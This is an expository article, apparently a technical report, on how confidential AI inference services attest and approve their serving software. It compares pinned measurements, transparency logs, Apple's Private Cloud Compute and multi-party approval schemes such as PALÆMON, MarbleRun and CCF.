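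Tinfoil acknowledges that the log records which binary GitHub built but does not prove that the binary matches the published source. It therefore makes the image reproducible byte for byte, so an auditor can rebuild it and compare. The image is a cut-down version of the Ubuntu operating system, which Tinfoil chose because GPUs need its wide range of drivers. The hardware's measurement covers the firmware and the core of the operating system, while the client checks the model's weights separately against values from the same release record.

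| | Cohere on AMD | Cohere on Intel | Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | The proxy on the customer's machine | Intel Trust Authority | The verifier on the user's device |
| Source of the expected values | Signed policies in a public repository | The same policies, registered with Intel | Measurements of GitHub's builds, in a public log |
| Holding to one approved release | No setting in the guides to verification and the API | No setting in those guides | A pinning feature, in beta |

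Tinfoil makes it easier for an auditor to trace how source code produces a measurement. But its ordinary check has the same limitation as Cohere's, because it confirms that the code matches a release the company has published, which the hospital may not have approved. Tinfoil's beta pinning feature comes closer to giving the hospital its own list of approved code.

Tinfoil publishes the hashes of its weights, which a laboratory with a secret model may not want to do. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work with Tinfoil on extending the approach to such models. The design keeps both gates, and the user's check would confirm that the TEE runs "the precise, approved software". Red Hat does not specify who approves the software.

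### What a correct pin leaves open

AEGIS shows what a pinned measurement can achieve under favourable conditions. It protects an API router, an intermediary that receives a customer's requests and forwards them to one of several AI providers. An ordinary router can read every request and alter every answer. In AEGIS, a small program inside a TEE passes the data along unchanged, while accounts, billing and scheduling run outside it and never handle the content.

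An auditor has to read 851 lines of code. Xie and colleagues tested whether AI coding agents could audit the program by planting ten faults in it, each breaking one of its security rules. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is encouraging for a small hospital, but the researchers planted the faults one at a time in a very small program, and they consider the result a pilot. An attacker with months to prepare would try to hide a fault among code that looks necessary.

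A serving stack for a large model is also much harder to read than a relay. AEGIS has 1,236 lines of code, while the most similar open-source gateway, which also changes the requests it handles, has 10,434 by the same count. An inference server adds the code that runs the model, and it depends on GPU drivers and an operating system. The AEGIS count leaves out its base image and build tools, which Xie and colleagues expect the wider community to audit once for everyone.

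Non-malicious, correctly pinned code can still leak data. AEGIS encrypts each answer but does not hide the size and timing of the pieces it arrives in. An observer can work out the length of each token (a word or part of a word) from those sizes and reconstruct some of the text. The router's operator is well placed to do this because all the traffic passes through its machines, as is the cloud company in the hospital's case. Cohere lists traffic patterns among the risks that remain in Model Vault. The service could pad its messages to a fixed size, but the hospital's auditor would have to know to ask for this. If the padding were part of the measured code, the operator could not turn it off.

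The pin also covers only the machine the client checked. AEGIS hands the request to an ordinary AI provider, which reads it in full on servers the client has not attested. A hospital would face the same problem if its approved serving code passed records to an outside search tool or database. The auditor therefore has to check where the code may send data as well as how it uses the data. AEGIS makes this easier by fixing the permitted destinations in the measured program.

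### Whom the hospital trusts if it delegates the check

Even NVIDIA, which sees no general need for source review, suggests a source review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build when code handles regulated data, such as patient records. However, few hospitals employ anyone who could audit the software that serves a model, and most would not want to pay for an audit.

The practical solution is for hospitals to delegate the check to an auditor, who reads and rebuilds each release once. Many hospitals share the cost, and client software applies the result to every connection. Each hospital has to choose the auditor but doesn't have to read any code. Most organisations handle their financial accounts this way. Delegation preserves the main benefit of data-owner control as long as the laboratory neither picks the auditor nor edits the list.

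A hospital that delegates the check still has to trust the auditor's skill and independence, as well as whoever writes the client. With Model Vault, Cohere writes the proxy that decides whether Cohere's own service is acceptable. The proxy's source is open to inspection, and Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* advises customers to fix its version in production so that it updates only when they choose. An auditor should examine the proxy as closely as the serving code, because a faulty client could accept any code. Cohere also offers to run the proxy itself, but only for demonstrations, since the customer then has to trust Cohere with that layer. A browser-based check has a related weakness if the company that runs the service also delivers the web page that does the checking.

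The client's check also depends on other parties. Secret Network's *Trust Model*, which documents the verification software for a different TEE service, warns that verification is only as strong as what that software trusts. The software has the identities of Intel's and AMD's root keys built in, but it accepts NVIDIA's keys from NVIDIA's website over an ordinary secure connection. It also includes a registry of known releases, and if a release is missing, it fetches a newer copy of the registry from GitHub. Anyone who could change that copy could add a release. If the hospital's client worked the same way, it would accept that release without asking the hospital.

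A hospital can reasonably trust Intel or an auditor more than a laboratory that would profit from its data. It should still ask for a list of everyone its client software depends on, including, most importantly, whoever can add a measurement (a hash that identifies a piece of code) to the set the client accepts.

### What happens to the pin after an update

The second objection is harder to answer. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* confirms that any change to the system image, the model or the configuration changes the measurements. A client pinned to the old measurements will then refuse to connect, even if the change fixes a security flaw. If the service updates every week and an audit takes a month, the hospital will be locked out most of the time or will depend on the operator to keep old releases running.

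Careful design reduces the number of updates that need a new audit. AEGIS keeps billing, accounts and scheduling outside the measured program, so the operator can change them without affecting the pin. The same principle supports the generic model loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. Some design choices still trade security for stability. Xie and colleagues considered building the AI provider's exact key into the program, which would stop an attacker with a fraudulent certificate from impersonating the provider. They left it out because providers change their keys routinely, and each change would have broken the service until the operator rebuilt the program and published a new measurement.

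Clients can also accept a new measurement automatically if it is signed with a key they already trust, which Xie and colleagues suggest for users who do not rebuild the code themselves. If the key belongs to the laboratory or the operator, updates are quick, but the hospital no longer controls which releases its client accepts. If it belongs to the hospital's auditor, the hospital keeps its veto without extra work for its staff, but each patch must wait for the auditor. The auditor could shorten the wait by reviewing only the changes since the last approved release, which is much less work when the patch is small and the build is reproducible. For an urgent flaw, the hospital would still have to decide in advance whether its client should stop sending records or keep using the old release until the signature arrives.

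## The case for letting the operator update if every release is published

An auditor who approves releases for one hospital can work at that hospital's pace, but the operator has to patch a flaw for all its customers at once. Suppose a service has 50 hospitals as customers, and each has a 95% chance of approving a patch within a week. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 approve it within the week is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If any hospital hasn't approved the patch by then, the operator has to either cut that hospital off or keep running the flawed release for it.

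Consumer services can't sensibly ask their customers to approve updates, because almost no customer has an auditor or could judge whether a new measurement is acceptable. Serving software also changes for ordinary reasons, such as a new driver or a faster way to run the model.

With a transparency log, the operator needs nobody's permission to update, but clients refuse any release that is missing from the log. A release that copies prompts would therefore leave lasting evidence against the company that issued it. Google relies on the same deterrent for its Android apps, stating that with a public log, "Any attempt to deploy a 'one-off' version will be detectable" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

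Few users of a confidential service can review every update themselves. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2023), by a group at Microsoft, therefore proposes that providers register signed statements about their releases in a public ledger, so that auditors can later examine the statements and hold the signer responsible for a false one.

### Exact hashes and signed releases

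A client can keep a list L of exact measurements and compare each measurement m with it:

accept m if m ∈ L

Alternatively, it can trust whoever holds a particular signing key K. Each release then carries a signature over its measurement m and a version number v, and the client sets a minimum version v_min:

accept m if K has signed (m, v) and v ≥ v_min

Intel's SGX supports both rules, because its evidence contains the program's hash as well as the signer's identity and a security version number.

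If the hospital keeps the list of exact hashes, the operator can switch between listed releases but cannot add one. It can even return to an old release with a known flaw if nobody has removed that release from the list. In the earlier example, the hospital accepted only R1 and R2, so the cloud company could not run a repaired R5 for the hospital, even in an emergency.

The signature rule gives this decision to the holder of K. If that is the operator, it can have every hospital's client accept R5 within an hour of finishing it, before any outsider has read it. The minimum version blocks releases below it but doesn't protect against a bad new one, because the signer picks the number and can label malicious code version 9 as easily as a genuine fix. The operator can also sign a special build for one hospital without the other customers learning that it exists.

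A client can prevent that secrecy by also requiring proof that the release is in a public log. The table assumes that the operator holds the signing key and the hospital keeps any list of exact hashes.

| Acceptance rule | What the operator can do alone | What the operator cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes | Switch between listed releases | Run a new release, even to fix a flaw |
| Signature and minimum version | Run any new release at once, including one built for a single customer | Return to a version below the minimum |
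| Signature, minimum version and log entry | Run any new release at once | Run it without leaving a public entry |

### How a transparency log works

Transparency logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into one short hash. Google's log for its Android apps uses one. An entry for a confidential AI service would contain the measurement of a release and perhaps its version number and signature.

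The log hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With entries for R1 to R4, the calculation is:

a = H(R1), b = H(R2), c = H(R3), d = H(R4)

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. Google publishes the key that outsiders need to verify its log's checkpoints.

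To show a client that R3 is in the log, the service sends an inclusion proof, which here consists of d and H(a, b). The client hashes the entry for R3 to get c, hashes c together with d, hashes H(a, b) together with the result, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries contains about 20 hashes. If the proof is missing or wrong, the client sends no data.

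Monitors can also use the tree to detect changes to old entries. If somebody replaced R2, b and every hash above it would change. A monitor that kept yesterday's checkpoint can ask for a consistency proof, a short set of hashes that shows today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

These proofs do not stop the log's operator from keeping two logs. It could show the hospital a tree that contains a malicious release and show everyone else a tree without it. Each tree would be consistent with its own past, and the hospital's inclusion proof would be valid. Somebody has to compare checkpoints to catch this, because two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator has cheated. Clients and monitors need to exchange checkpoints through a channel the operator doesn't control, or clients can require independent witnesses to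 sign each checkpoint as well. If the same company signs the software and runs the log, and nobody compares its checkpoints, the log adds little to the company's signature.

A log can also expose a stolen signing key. Google points out that its published records let people detect unauthorised changes to software even if the files are correctly signed. Clients will refuse a release that is not logged, so a thief who signs a release must also log it to get clients to accept it, and the company will then find an entry it did not make.

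### Apple's original design

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, or PCC, is the best-documented service of this kind. When a request to Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, is too demanding for a phone or laptop, PCC handles it. When PCC started in 2024, Apple owned the models, ran the machines and wrote both the serving software and the client on the user's device. Users had no list of approved releases, so they had to rely on the log of published releases instead of an auditor like the hospital's.

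Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original technical description, describes how a device checks the evidence from available servers before sending a request. The device encrypts the request's key only for servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. The log is in effect a list of exact hashes that only Apple can add to.

A match gives more assurance if nobody can change the software afterwards, so Apple restricts its own staff. A server can run only code from a set that Apple has signed, and that set stays fixed while the server runs. The servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, even for repairing an outage, and any logs and metrics that leave them must be of types Apple specified in advance.

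Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, along with some of the security-critical source code. It also provides the Virtual Research Environment, which lets researchers run a nearly unmodified copy of the server software on a Mac. SecurityWeek reported that Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million to people who find serious flaws. Apple also says a user's device may show an alert if it detects inconsistencies with PCC.

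But the publication rule has a significant gap, because users can start sending data to a release before researchers can inspect it. Devices will use a release only after its measurement enters the log, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the image, or less if the relevant software update comes out sooner. Until then, outsiders have only the logged hash. They can use it to see that a release exists and to show later that Apple ran a particular program, but not to examine the software.

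### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple began running part of the service on machines it does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors that support TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. According to Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable*, the model running there is AFM 3 Cloud Pro, one of three server models in Apple's new generation.

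Google and Apple divide the operator's work. Google runs the machines, but Apple keeps complete control of the PCC software, and Apple devices trust only releases that Apple has approved. The log therefore supports updates by Apple, the model owner and service provider, but not by Google.

Apple's transparency rule also covers the firmware, the host's operating system and the layers above them, up to the application. In Google's account of the project, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say that the two companies built an open-source host stack for it. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that the servers attest both the host and the protected guest system. If devices check all of this, Google cannot make even a routine change to the measured host software without Apple's agreement.

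One of the two safeguards Apple added against compromised hardware is an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. Ordinary attestation can confirm that a chip is genuine, but an attacker might have tampered with a genuine machine on its way to the data centre or swapped it for another one. The machine must therefore also be one that Apple has recorded in the ledger.

As the other safeguard, Apple requires software attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for components that could leak user data if compromised. This protects well against the forged evidence that threatens the Weight Custody Manifest, because an attacker who can forge one vendor's evidence still needs to defeat the other's. It protects less against an attack that reads memory directly, since NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate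 their memory.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. Google could not comply by loading different software, because Apple's devices would not use it. Google could give investigators physical access to the machines, but privacy would then depend on the hardware. A government could also order Apple to approve a release that copies requests. The public log would not prevent this, but it would contain an entry for the release.

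### How much had arrived by late 2026

In its announcement of 8 June, Apple said the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, but it did not list what was still missing. It promised to publish all binaries, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. It said an updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow later in the year.

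People were already using the service while Apple was still adding protections. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported on 6 July that Apple had begun asking users for permission before sending their data to Google Cloud. The change had reached some apps in iOS 26, the version then in general use. Some users' data could therefore reach Google's machines before the protections were complete, although users could refuse when prompted.

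That summer, Apple expanded the front page of its security guide on 7 July and made a smaller update on 14 August, according to the *Change record* (2026) of ConductAtlas, a company that tracks changes to published policies. The July version lists chapters on the log's protocol and on inspecting releases, but ConductAtlas shows none named after Google Cloud. The August version was still current when ConductAtlas last checked the page on 21 October. These changes don't look like the promised update, though Apple may have updated individual chapters without changing the front page.

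Apple released the new Apple Intelligence to the public on 14 September (Apple, 2026). It does not appear to have announced since then that the Google Cloud version has all the protections, or that the research programme for that version has opened. The design may be fully in place, but the public evidence does not show this.

Apple's independent audits do not settle the matter either. Apple publishes quarterly reports on how it prepares and checks PCC servers, but the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves. The latest report listed in July covers the year to 30 April 2026, before the extension to Google Cloud.

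### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft publishes a policy for the software in its confidential inferencing service. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) describes a language model that runs inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. A publicly verifiable policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request). Including the system prompt is sensible, because changing it can alter what the model does with a user's data even if the code stays the same.

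A published policy shows users what the service accepts today. The ledger that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose would add a history of what each provider signed and when. Without it, a company could relax its policy for an afternoon and restore it before anybody noticed. Apple publishes the binaries so that anyone can examine them, whereas the ledger proposal relies on signed statements that make a particular organisation answerable for a claim about the code. Signed statements could therefore also work for a company that shows its code only to selected auditors, but users would then have to trust those auditors.

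Google runs a similar consumer service called Private AI Compute, which processes requests from people's devices with its Gemini models. Google promises that nobody else, not even Google, can access a user's data, but it plans to add deeper independent verification only later. The security company NCC Group (2025) has audited parts of the system, including its transparency log. It noted that the system relies on proprietary hardware, which limits how much other researchers can check.

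Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that the service can now keep a persistent memory for each user across devices, which makes updates riskier. When a service forgets each request, a bad release can read only what users send while it is running. With stored memory, it might also read what they sent months earlier to a safe release. Logging the new release would not protect the old data unless the release also had no access to the memory's keys until someone had checked it.

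Meta's equivalent, Private Processing for WhatsApp, shows why the quality of the published material matters. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and rated its lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction in a binary could add a back door.

### If the log reveals a bad release too late

A release log is much more useful for tracing a leak than for preventing one. A client may send a patient's record a minute after a release enters the log. If an auditor finds hidden code that copies records three weeks later, the auditor can use the log to prove which release contained it, but nobody can retrieve the patient's record.

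Fear of blame still prevents some leaks. A company has little reason to issue a malicious release if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that someone discovers the release and traces it to the company, L is what the company would lose, and G is what it would gain. For a company that sells privacy to hundreds of millions of people, L is enormous. For a thief who has stolen its signing key it may be close to zero, because the evidence points to the company. The company can spot the unexpected entry and respond, but by then the thief may already have the data.

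The calculation also assumes that finding a flaw reveals whether it was deliberate. A developer who wants to leak data can plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming error. If a researcher finds it, the company can apologise, fix it and pay the reward. The log would preserve the faulty release for inspection, but it would not show whether the flaw was planted.

The objection is even stronger for the laboratory in the hospital example, because a public record of a theft would not get the weights back. Apple largely avoids this problem because it approves the software that handles its own models. Letting the operator update the software alone suits a service whose weights are public or whose operator owns the model. In other cases, the laboratory has good reason to keep its veto over the key, even if it is happy for the operator to publish every release.

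#### Outside inspection

Publishing software helps only if capable people examine it, and in Apple's case at least some do. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that one of the security company's researchers found using the Virtual Research Environment. The flaw let an attacker write files with the highest system privileges while a server was starting up, and redirect operational data about AI requests to an outside machine. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

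This is good evidence that a company's tools and rewards can produce real scrutiny. But the flaw was in genuine software that Apple had published, so comparing the software's measurement with the log would not have revealed it. Inspectors have to find a fault before an attacker does, and a deliberately hidden fault should be harder to find than an accidental one.

Inspectors can work faster if they have the full source and can reproduce the build, as described in the previous section. Apple publishes binaries of everything that runs, but without the source, inspectors have to reconstruct much of the logic. For a large serving stack that changes every few weeks, this could easily take longer than a release stays in use.

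#### Making it hard to single out one user

Apple also tries to ensure that nobody can attack a chosen user without a broad attack on the whole system. It removes identifying information from the part of a request that its routing systems can read. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without linking it to a person. The load balancer then picks a small group of servers without receiving the user's identity, and the device encrypts the request for only those servers.

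An attacker who controls a few servers therefore can't steer a particular user's requests to them. The protection is statistical, so it weakens with heavy use. If the attacker can read a fraction f of all requests, and each request goes to servers at random, the chance of reading at least one of a user's n requests is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. The attacker would not know in advance whose request it was, but the text might contain a name or other identifying details.

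The arrangement also depends on the separation between the companies involved. If the relay shared its records with Apple, for example, users' addresses would no longer be hidden. Trail of Bits found another weakness in Meta's service, where a malicious server could identify users by giving each a different encryption key. Apple guards against this by publishing the keys in its log, so users can check that everyone gets the same ones.

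A malicious release could still choose its targets after decrypting their requests. For example, it could copy only the prompts that mention a certain person. Anonymous routing would not stop this, but it forces the attacker to run the code for a wide range of users and to log the same release that everyone else can inspect. This makes discovery more likely, provided inspectors look for code that reacts to rare words or names.

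This defence protects the hospital much less than it protects a phone user. A business customer normally has an account, a contract and perhaps its own machines, so the operator knows which requests come from it. The operator could log a special release and run it only on the hospital's machines. Others would see the log entry but might take it for a test version. The hospital's client should therefore also check that other customers use the same release, which requires the operator to publish where each release is running.

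#### Waiting before a release becomes active

A client can also refuse a release until it has been in the log for a set time. Suppose clients wait d days and inspectors need T days to find a malicious function. If the software is available for inspection from the start, the function can run undetected for

max(0, T − d) days

With T = 10, a wait of 14 days would prevent the leak, and a wait of 3 days would leave users exposed for a week. But if the operator publishes the software b days after the log entry, the exposure grows to max(0, b + T − d) days. Under Apple's 90-day limit, even a two-month wait could leave users exposed for 40 days. To be useful, the delay would have to start when inspectors receive the software, and even then no delay would prevent the leak if they never found the function.

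Waiting also delays fixes. If a patch takes effect 14 days after the operator publishes it, users stay on the flawed release in the meantime, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to help them find the flaw. The delay therefore undermines the best argument for letting the operator update alone, which is that urgent patches cannot wait.

An operator could use a long delay for ordinary updates and a short one for emergencies. But if the operator alone decides what counts as an emergency, it can label a malicious release as one. The short delay is safe only if someone else, such as an outside auditor, has to confirm that the patch is urgent and contains nothing beyond the fix, which means the operator could no longer make emergency updates alone.

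## The case for joint approval of every change

Joint approval requires outside confirmation for every change, not only for emergency patches. The laboratory, the hospital and the cloud company, or people acting for them, must agree to a release before it can receive anyone's secrets.

The serving code holds the laboratory's weights and the hospital's records in readable form at the same time, so anyone who can change the code without the others' approval can take something that belongs to someone else. Under the earlier proposals, a laboratory could copy prompts this way, or an operator could leak weights.

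Joint approval also protects each organisation from its own staff and makes an outside attack harder. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking over any one organisation's signing key. If one key is enough to change the code, the attacker has a 2% chance of success. If all three organisations must sign and their security failures are independent, the chance falls to 0.02^3, or 0.0008%. Real failures are less independent, for example when all three keep their keys with the same cloud provider, but the attack is still harder than when one key is enough.

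*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) assumes that no individual is trustworthy, including the developers who write the software and the security experts who write the policies.

### How a change gets approved

Gregor and colleagues built PALÆMON, a key service that runs in a TEE. One of its first users was a company that sold machine-learning software. A customer ran the software on private training data and had to keep the data and the resulting model secret from the company, while the company had to keep its code secret from the customer. The customer then wanted to move the work to a cloud, where the software would still need regular updates.

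A PALÆMON policy lists the measurements of the programs that may receive each secret, along with a hash of the files they may load. It can also name a policy board, in which case a change goes through these steps:

1. Someone with the right certificate submits a new version of the policy, for example one that contains the measurement of a patched release.
2. PALÆMON contacts each board member's approval service and checks the service's certificate.
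3. Each service approves or rejects the change. The board member behind it may be a person, a program that analyses source code, or an outside organisation that validates software for its clients.
4. If enough members approve and no member with a veto objects, PALÆMON adopts the new policy.
5. The patched release starts and sends its evidence. PALÆMON gives it the secrets only if its measurement and files match the policy.

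Voting takes almost no time. In the worst case tested, an approval service on another continent took 1.36 seconds to respond. Any serious delay comes from people reviewing the code.

A malicious update to PALÆMON could release every secret it holds, so its own updates also need a board's approval. A certificate authority running in another TEE certifies genuine copies of PALÆMON. The list of genuine versions is part of the authority's program, so nobody can alter the list without changing the authority's measurement.

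Gregor and colleagues also describe a production system similar to the hospital's. A company that converts handwritten documents into digital text used PALÆMON to keep its models secret from customers and the customers' images secret from the company. Each image took 1.2 seconds to process, compared with 0.3 seconds without protection.

SCONE, a commercial platform for running programs in TEEs, now includes the same approach. In the current version, board members approve a policy by signing it. Version 5.10 added a hash of the policy to the audit log. The server manufacturer Supermicro (2026) promotes SCONE for confidential AI.

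Three other systems follow a similar sequence. MarbleRun, from Edgeless Systems, keeps its allow-list in a file called a manifest, which a program called the Coordinator enforces. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is for services that several organisations govern together. Members vote on proposals, and a set of programmed rules called the constitution determines which ones pass. Dstack, mentioned earlier for its builds inside TEEs, can keep its allow-list in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain. Phala, which runs a cloud service based on dstack, documents this arrangement.

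| | MarbleRun | CCF | Dstack with a multi-signature wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A user uploads a new manifest | A member submits a signed list of actions | A signer queues a transaction that adds a measurement |
| Approval | The other users upload the same manifest | Members submit signed ballots, and the constitution determines the result | Enough signers approve, and a waiting period may follow |
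| Enforcement | The Coordinator gives secrets only to software that matches the manifest | CCF applies an accepted proposal automatically | The key service checks the contract before it releases keys |
| Record | The Coordinator's log | A ledger that contains every proposal and vote in plain text | The public blockchain |

Edgeless Systems' *Updating a manifest* gives an example with two users, Alice and Bob. After Alice uploads a manifest, MarbleRun's Coordinator reports that one acknowledgement is missing. Bob can download and inspect the pending manifest before uploading it himself, and either of them can cancel the update. After they approve it, old programs keep running until someone restarts them, so the operator has to carry out the update as well as agree to it. Multi-party updates are available only in MarbleRun's Enterprise edition.

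CCF's ballots are small programs. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* explains that a ballot can accept or reject a proposal outright or set a condition, such as accepting a certificate only if it is valid for no more than a year. CCF reruns every ballot when a new one arrives, because the service's state may have changed since the earlier votes.

In dstack, a measurement links the vote to the software. According to the security firm zkSecurity, which audited dstack, the protected machine records a hash of its container configuration before it receives any keys. Lit Protocol, a key-management service that uses dstack, says that if it deploys a release its signers have not approved, the release starts but gets no keys and cannot serve anyone.

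### Settings that let one party act alone

These systems support joint approval, but most can also be configured to let a single party make changes. One example policy in SCONE's documentation requires signatures from two of three ordinary voters and from both members with a veto. The next example adds an owner who can overrule everyone else.

In MarbleRun, the UpdateThreshold setting determines how many users must approve a new manifest. By default, all of them must. If it is set to 1, the user who submits the manifest needs no one else's approval, according to Edgeless Systems.

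The manifest can also accept any release from a named signer that meets a minimum version, so the other parties get no vote on those releases. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest and deployment updates* says clients have to trust the vendors of such packages. A group that wants to approve every change therefore needs a manifest that specifies exact hashes.

Edgeless Systems also makes Contrast, a product for protected virtual machines. A Contrast manifest can list several owners' keys, but according to Edgeless Systems' *The manifest*, any one of those keys is enough to set a new manifest. One owner can also overwrite another's update by accident. The company's *Manifest update* describes an option that rejects an update if the manifest's history has changed unexpectedly. This prevents accidental overwrites, but it doesn't stop one owner from deliberately changing the manifest.

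Phala's documents appear to disagree about whether dstack requires several signatures and a waiting period for every change to the authorised measurements. *On-chain Governance Model* says it does, but *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* calls both safeguards optional and "not part of dstack", and its simplest setup has one administrator whose changes take effect immediately. *Understanding Onchain KMS* says the owner of each application's contract can add new code. The owner is at first whoever deployed the application, though they can transfer ownership to a group. Even then, the group does not control all the software that handles its secrets, because Phala operates a separate contract that lists the approved operating systems.

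Lit Protocol requires several signatures, but it controls the wallet that collects them. The rule protects its users from a single dishonest employee but not from the company. The Weight Custody Manifest's two signatures also leave out the data owner. Before it sends any records, the hospital should therefore find out who holds the keys and confirm through attestation that the approval rule is in force.

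### Separate policies instead of a vote

The parties can also reach agreement without voting. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a service that lets data owners combine confidential data without trusting one another or the operator. Each owner encrypts its data and sets its own policy for the key. When a program starts in the TEE, a verifier issues a signed token describing the program, and each owner's policy determines whether that token is sufficient to release the key.

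In Google's *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space*, two fictional banks analyse their customer lists with a program that can reach each bank's data only if it meets that bank's conditions. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, several parties can agree on one program by putting the same container hash in their policies.

For the hospital's service, the laboratory would write the policy for the weights' key and the hospital the policy for the records' key. A release could receive both keys only if it were on both their lists (M ∩ D). The cloud company wouldn't need a policy because it can refuse to launch a release.

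This arrangement is simpler than a board, and each owner can withdraw its consent without asking the others. A hospital that rejects a release blocks only the use of its own records, so other hospitals can go ahead. The main drawback is coordination, because the laboratory and the hospital must each update a policy before a new release can work with both secrets.

Separate policies are not enough when the parties share a secret. If the laboratory trains a special version of its model on the hospital's records, the new weights contain information from both parties, and whoever holds the key could decrypt them alone. Google Cloud's solution is to split the key into shares, one for each owner, that can be combined only inside an approved program. A shared key service such as PALÆMON also needs joint approval, because a change to the service could expose everyone's secrets.

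Confidential Space still relies heavily on Google, which runs the machines and, by default, the verifier. In May 2026, Google Cloud announced in its *Confidential Space release notes* that customers could use Intel Trust Authority as an independent verifier. Google Cloud's security overview also excludes attacks on Google Cloud's own infrastructure from its scope and assumes that the owners have reviewed the program before sharing anything with it.

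### How many parties should sign

Suppose each of three approvers has a 0.9 chance of approving a good change within a day, independently of the others. The chances of success are:

all three: 0.9^3 = 0.729

at least two: 3 × 0.9^2 × 0.1 + 0.9^3 = 0.972

Unanimity therefore succeeds within a day 72.9% of the time, and a rule of two out of three succeeds 97.2% of the time. If an approver who missed the first day has the same chance on the second, each has a 99% chance of approving within two days, and the chance that all three do is 0.99^3, or 97.0%. In this model, requiring unanimity adds about one day. The delay is longer if a difficult patch slows everyone at once, or if someone objects.

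Gregor and colleagues give a security argument for a lower threshold. If at most f of the n members are dishonest or careless, a threshold of f + 1 ensures that at least one reliable member approves every change. The threshold also cannot exceed n − f, or the unreliable members could block a good change by refusing to sign. With three members and one unreliable, a threshold of two satisfies both conditions.

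This argument assumes that reliable members all look for the same dangers, but in the hospital's service they look for different ones. Suppose a new release logs prompts to help the laboratory detect distillation. The laboratory finds no risk to its weights and the cloud company finds no outdated software, so both approve in good faith. Under a two-out-of-three rule, they outvote the hospital, whose records the release will copy. The hospital's client could still refuse to send anything new, but the release could read any records that the service already stores under the shared policy.

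CCF's documentation gives an example of such a vote, in which one of three members rejects a proposal but it passes because the other two accept it. The proposal adds a fourth member, which suggests another danger. If the laboratory and the cloud company admitted an ally, the hospital would be one of four members. A strict majority of four is three, as Microsoft notes, so the other members could then pass anything without the hospital. Changes to the board therefore need at least as much protection as changes to the code.

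### Consent from each party at risk

A better rule requires consent from each party whose assets a change could expose. If E(c) is the set of parties that change c puts at risk, and S is the set of parties that have signed, the rule is:

accept c if E(c) ⊆ S

The laboratory and the hospital must both approve a new release of the serving code, because it handles the laboratory's weights and the hospital's records. The cloud company does not need to sign the release, because it can protect its machines by refusing to launch it. Billing software that runs outside the TEE and never receives the secrets does not need approval from the laboratory or the hospital.

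If each signer has a 90% chance of approving a change within a day, the laboratory and the hospital, with one signer each, have an 81% chance of both approving it in that time. They can raise this to 94.5% by appointing three signers each and requiring any two to approve, which gives each organisation a 97.2% chance of approving. SCONE supports this arrangement because its policies can contain rules within rules.

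| Rule for a new release | Approval within a day | Can the laboratory and the operator outvote the hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| All three parties | 72.9% | No |
| Any two parties | 97.2% | Yes |
| Laboratory and hospital | 81.0% | No |
| Laboratory and hospital, with any two of three signers each | 94.5% | No |

The last rule is nearly as fast as a simple majority and does not let anyone expose the hospital's records without its consent. It also prevents one dishonest employee from approving code on an organisation's behalf.

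PALÆMON can already support such a rule by giving some board members a veto. Gregor and colleagues suggest that a data provider might supply data only to applications whose policy gives it a veto. A similar idea exists for firmware updates, where several companies may supply parts of one device. Moran and Takayama (2024), in *SUIT Manifest Extensions for Multiple Trust Domains*, propose a format that gives organisations that distrust each other different rights over different components.

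Someone still has to decide what a change could expose, and that person could label a dangerous change harmless. The parties can avoid arguing over each patch by agreeing in advance which components need joint approval. The simplest rule requires both signatures for any change to software that runs inside the TEE, even one that looks trivial, and lets the operator manage the rest.

### Deadlock and bargaining

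If everyone has to sign every change, one lost key can freeze the allow-list permanently, because replacing that key is also a change. Phala advises groups that lose a key to have the remaining signers approve a replacement immediately, which works only if the rule does not require every key. Having three signers in each organisation also solves this problem, since an organisation can lose one key and still vote.

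A failure of the key service can also cause a deadlock. MarbleRun offers joint recovery, in which every party must contribute its own secret to restart a failed Coordinator. This stops one party from restarting it alone, but a party that has lost its secret can keep the whole service down. Each party therefore needs a backup of its secret, preferably held by a second person.

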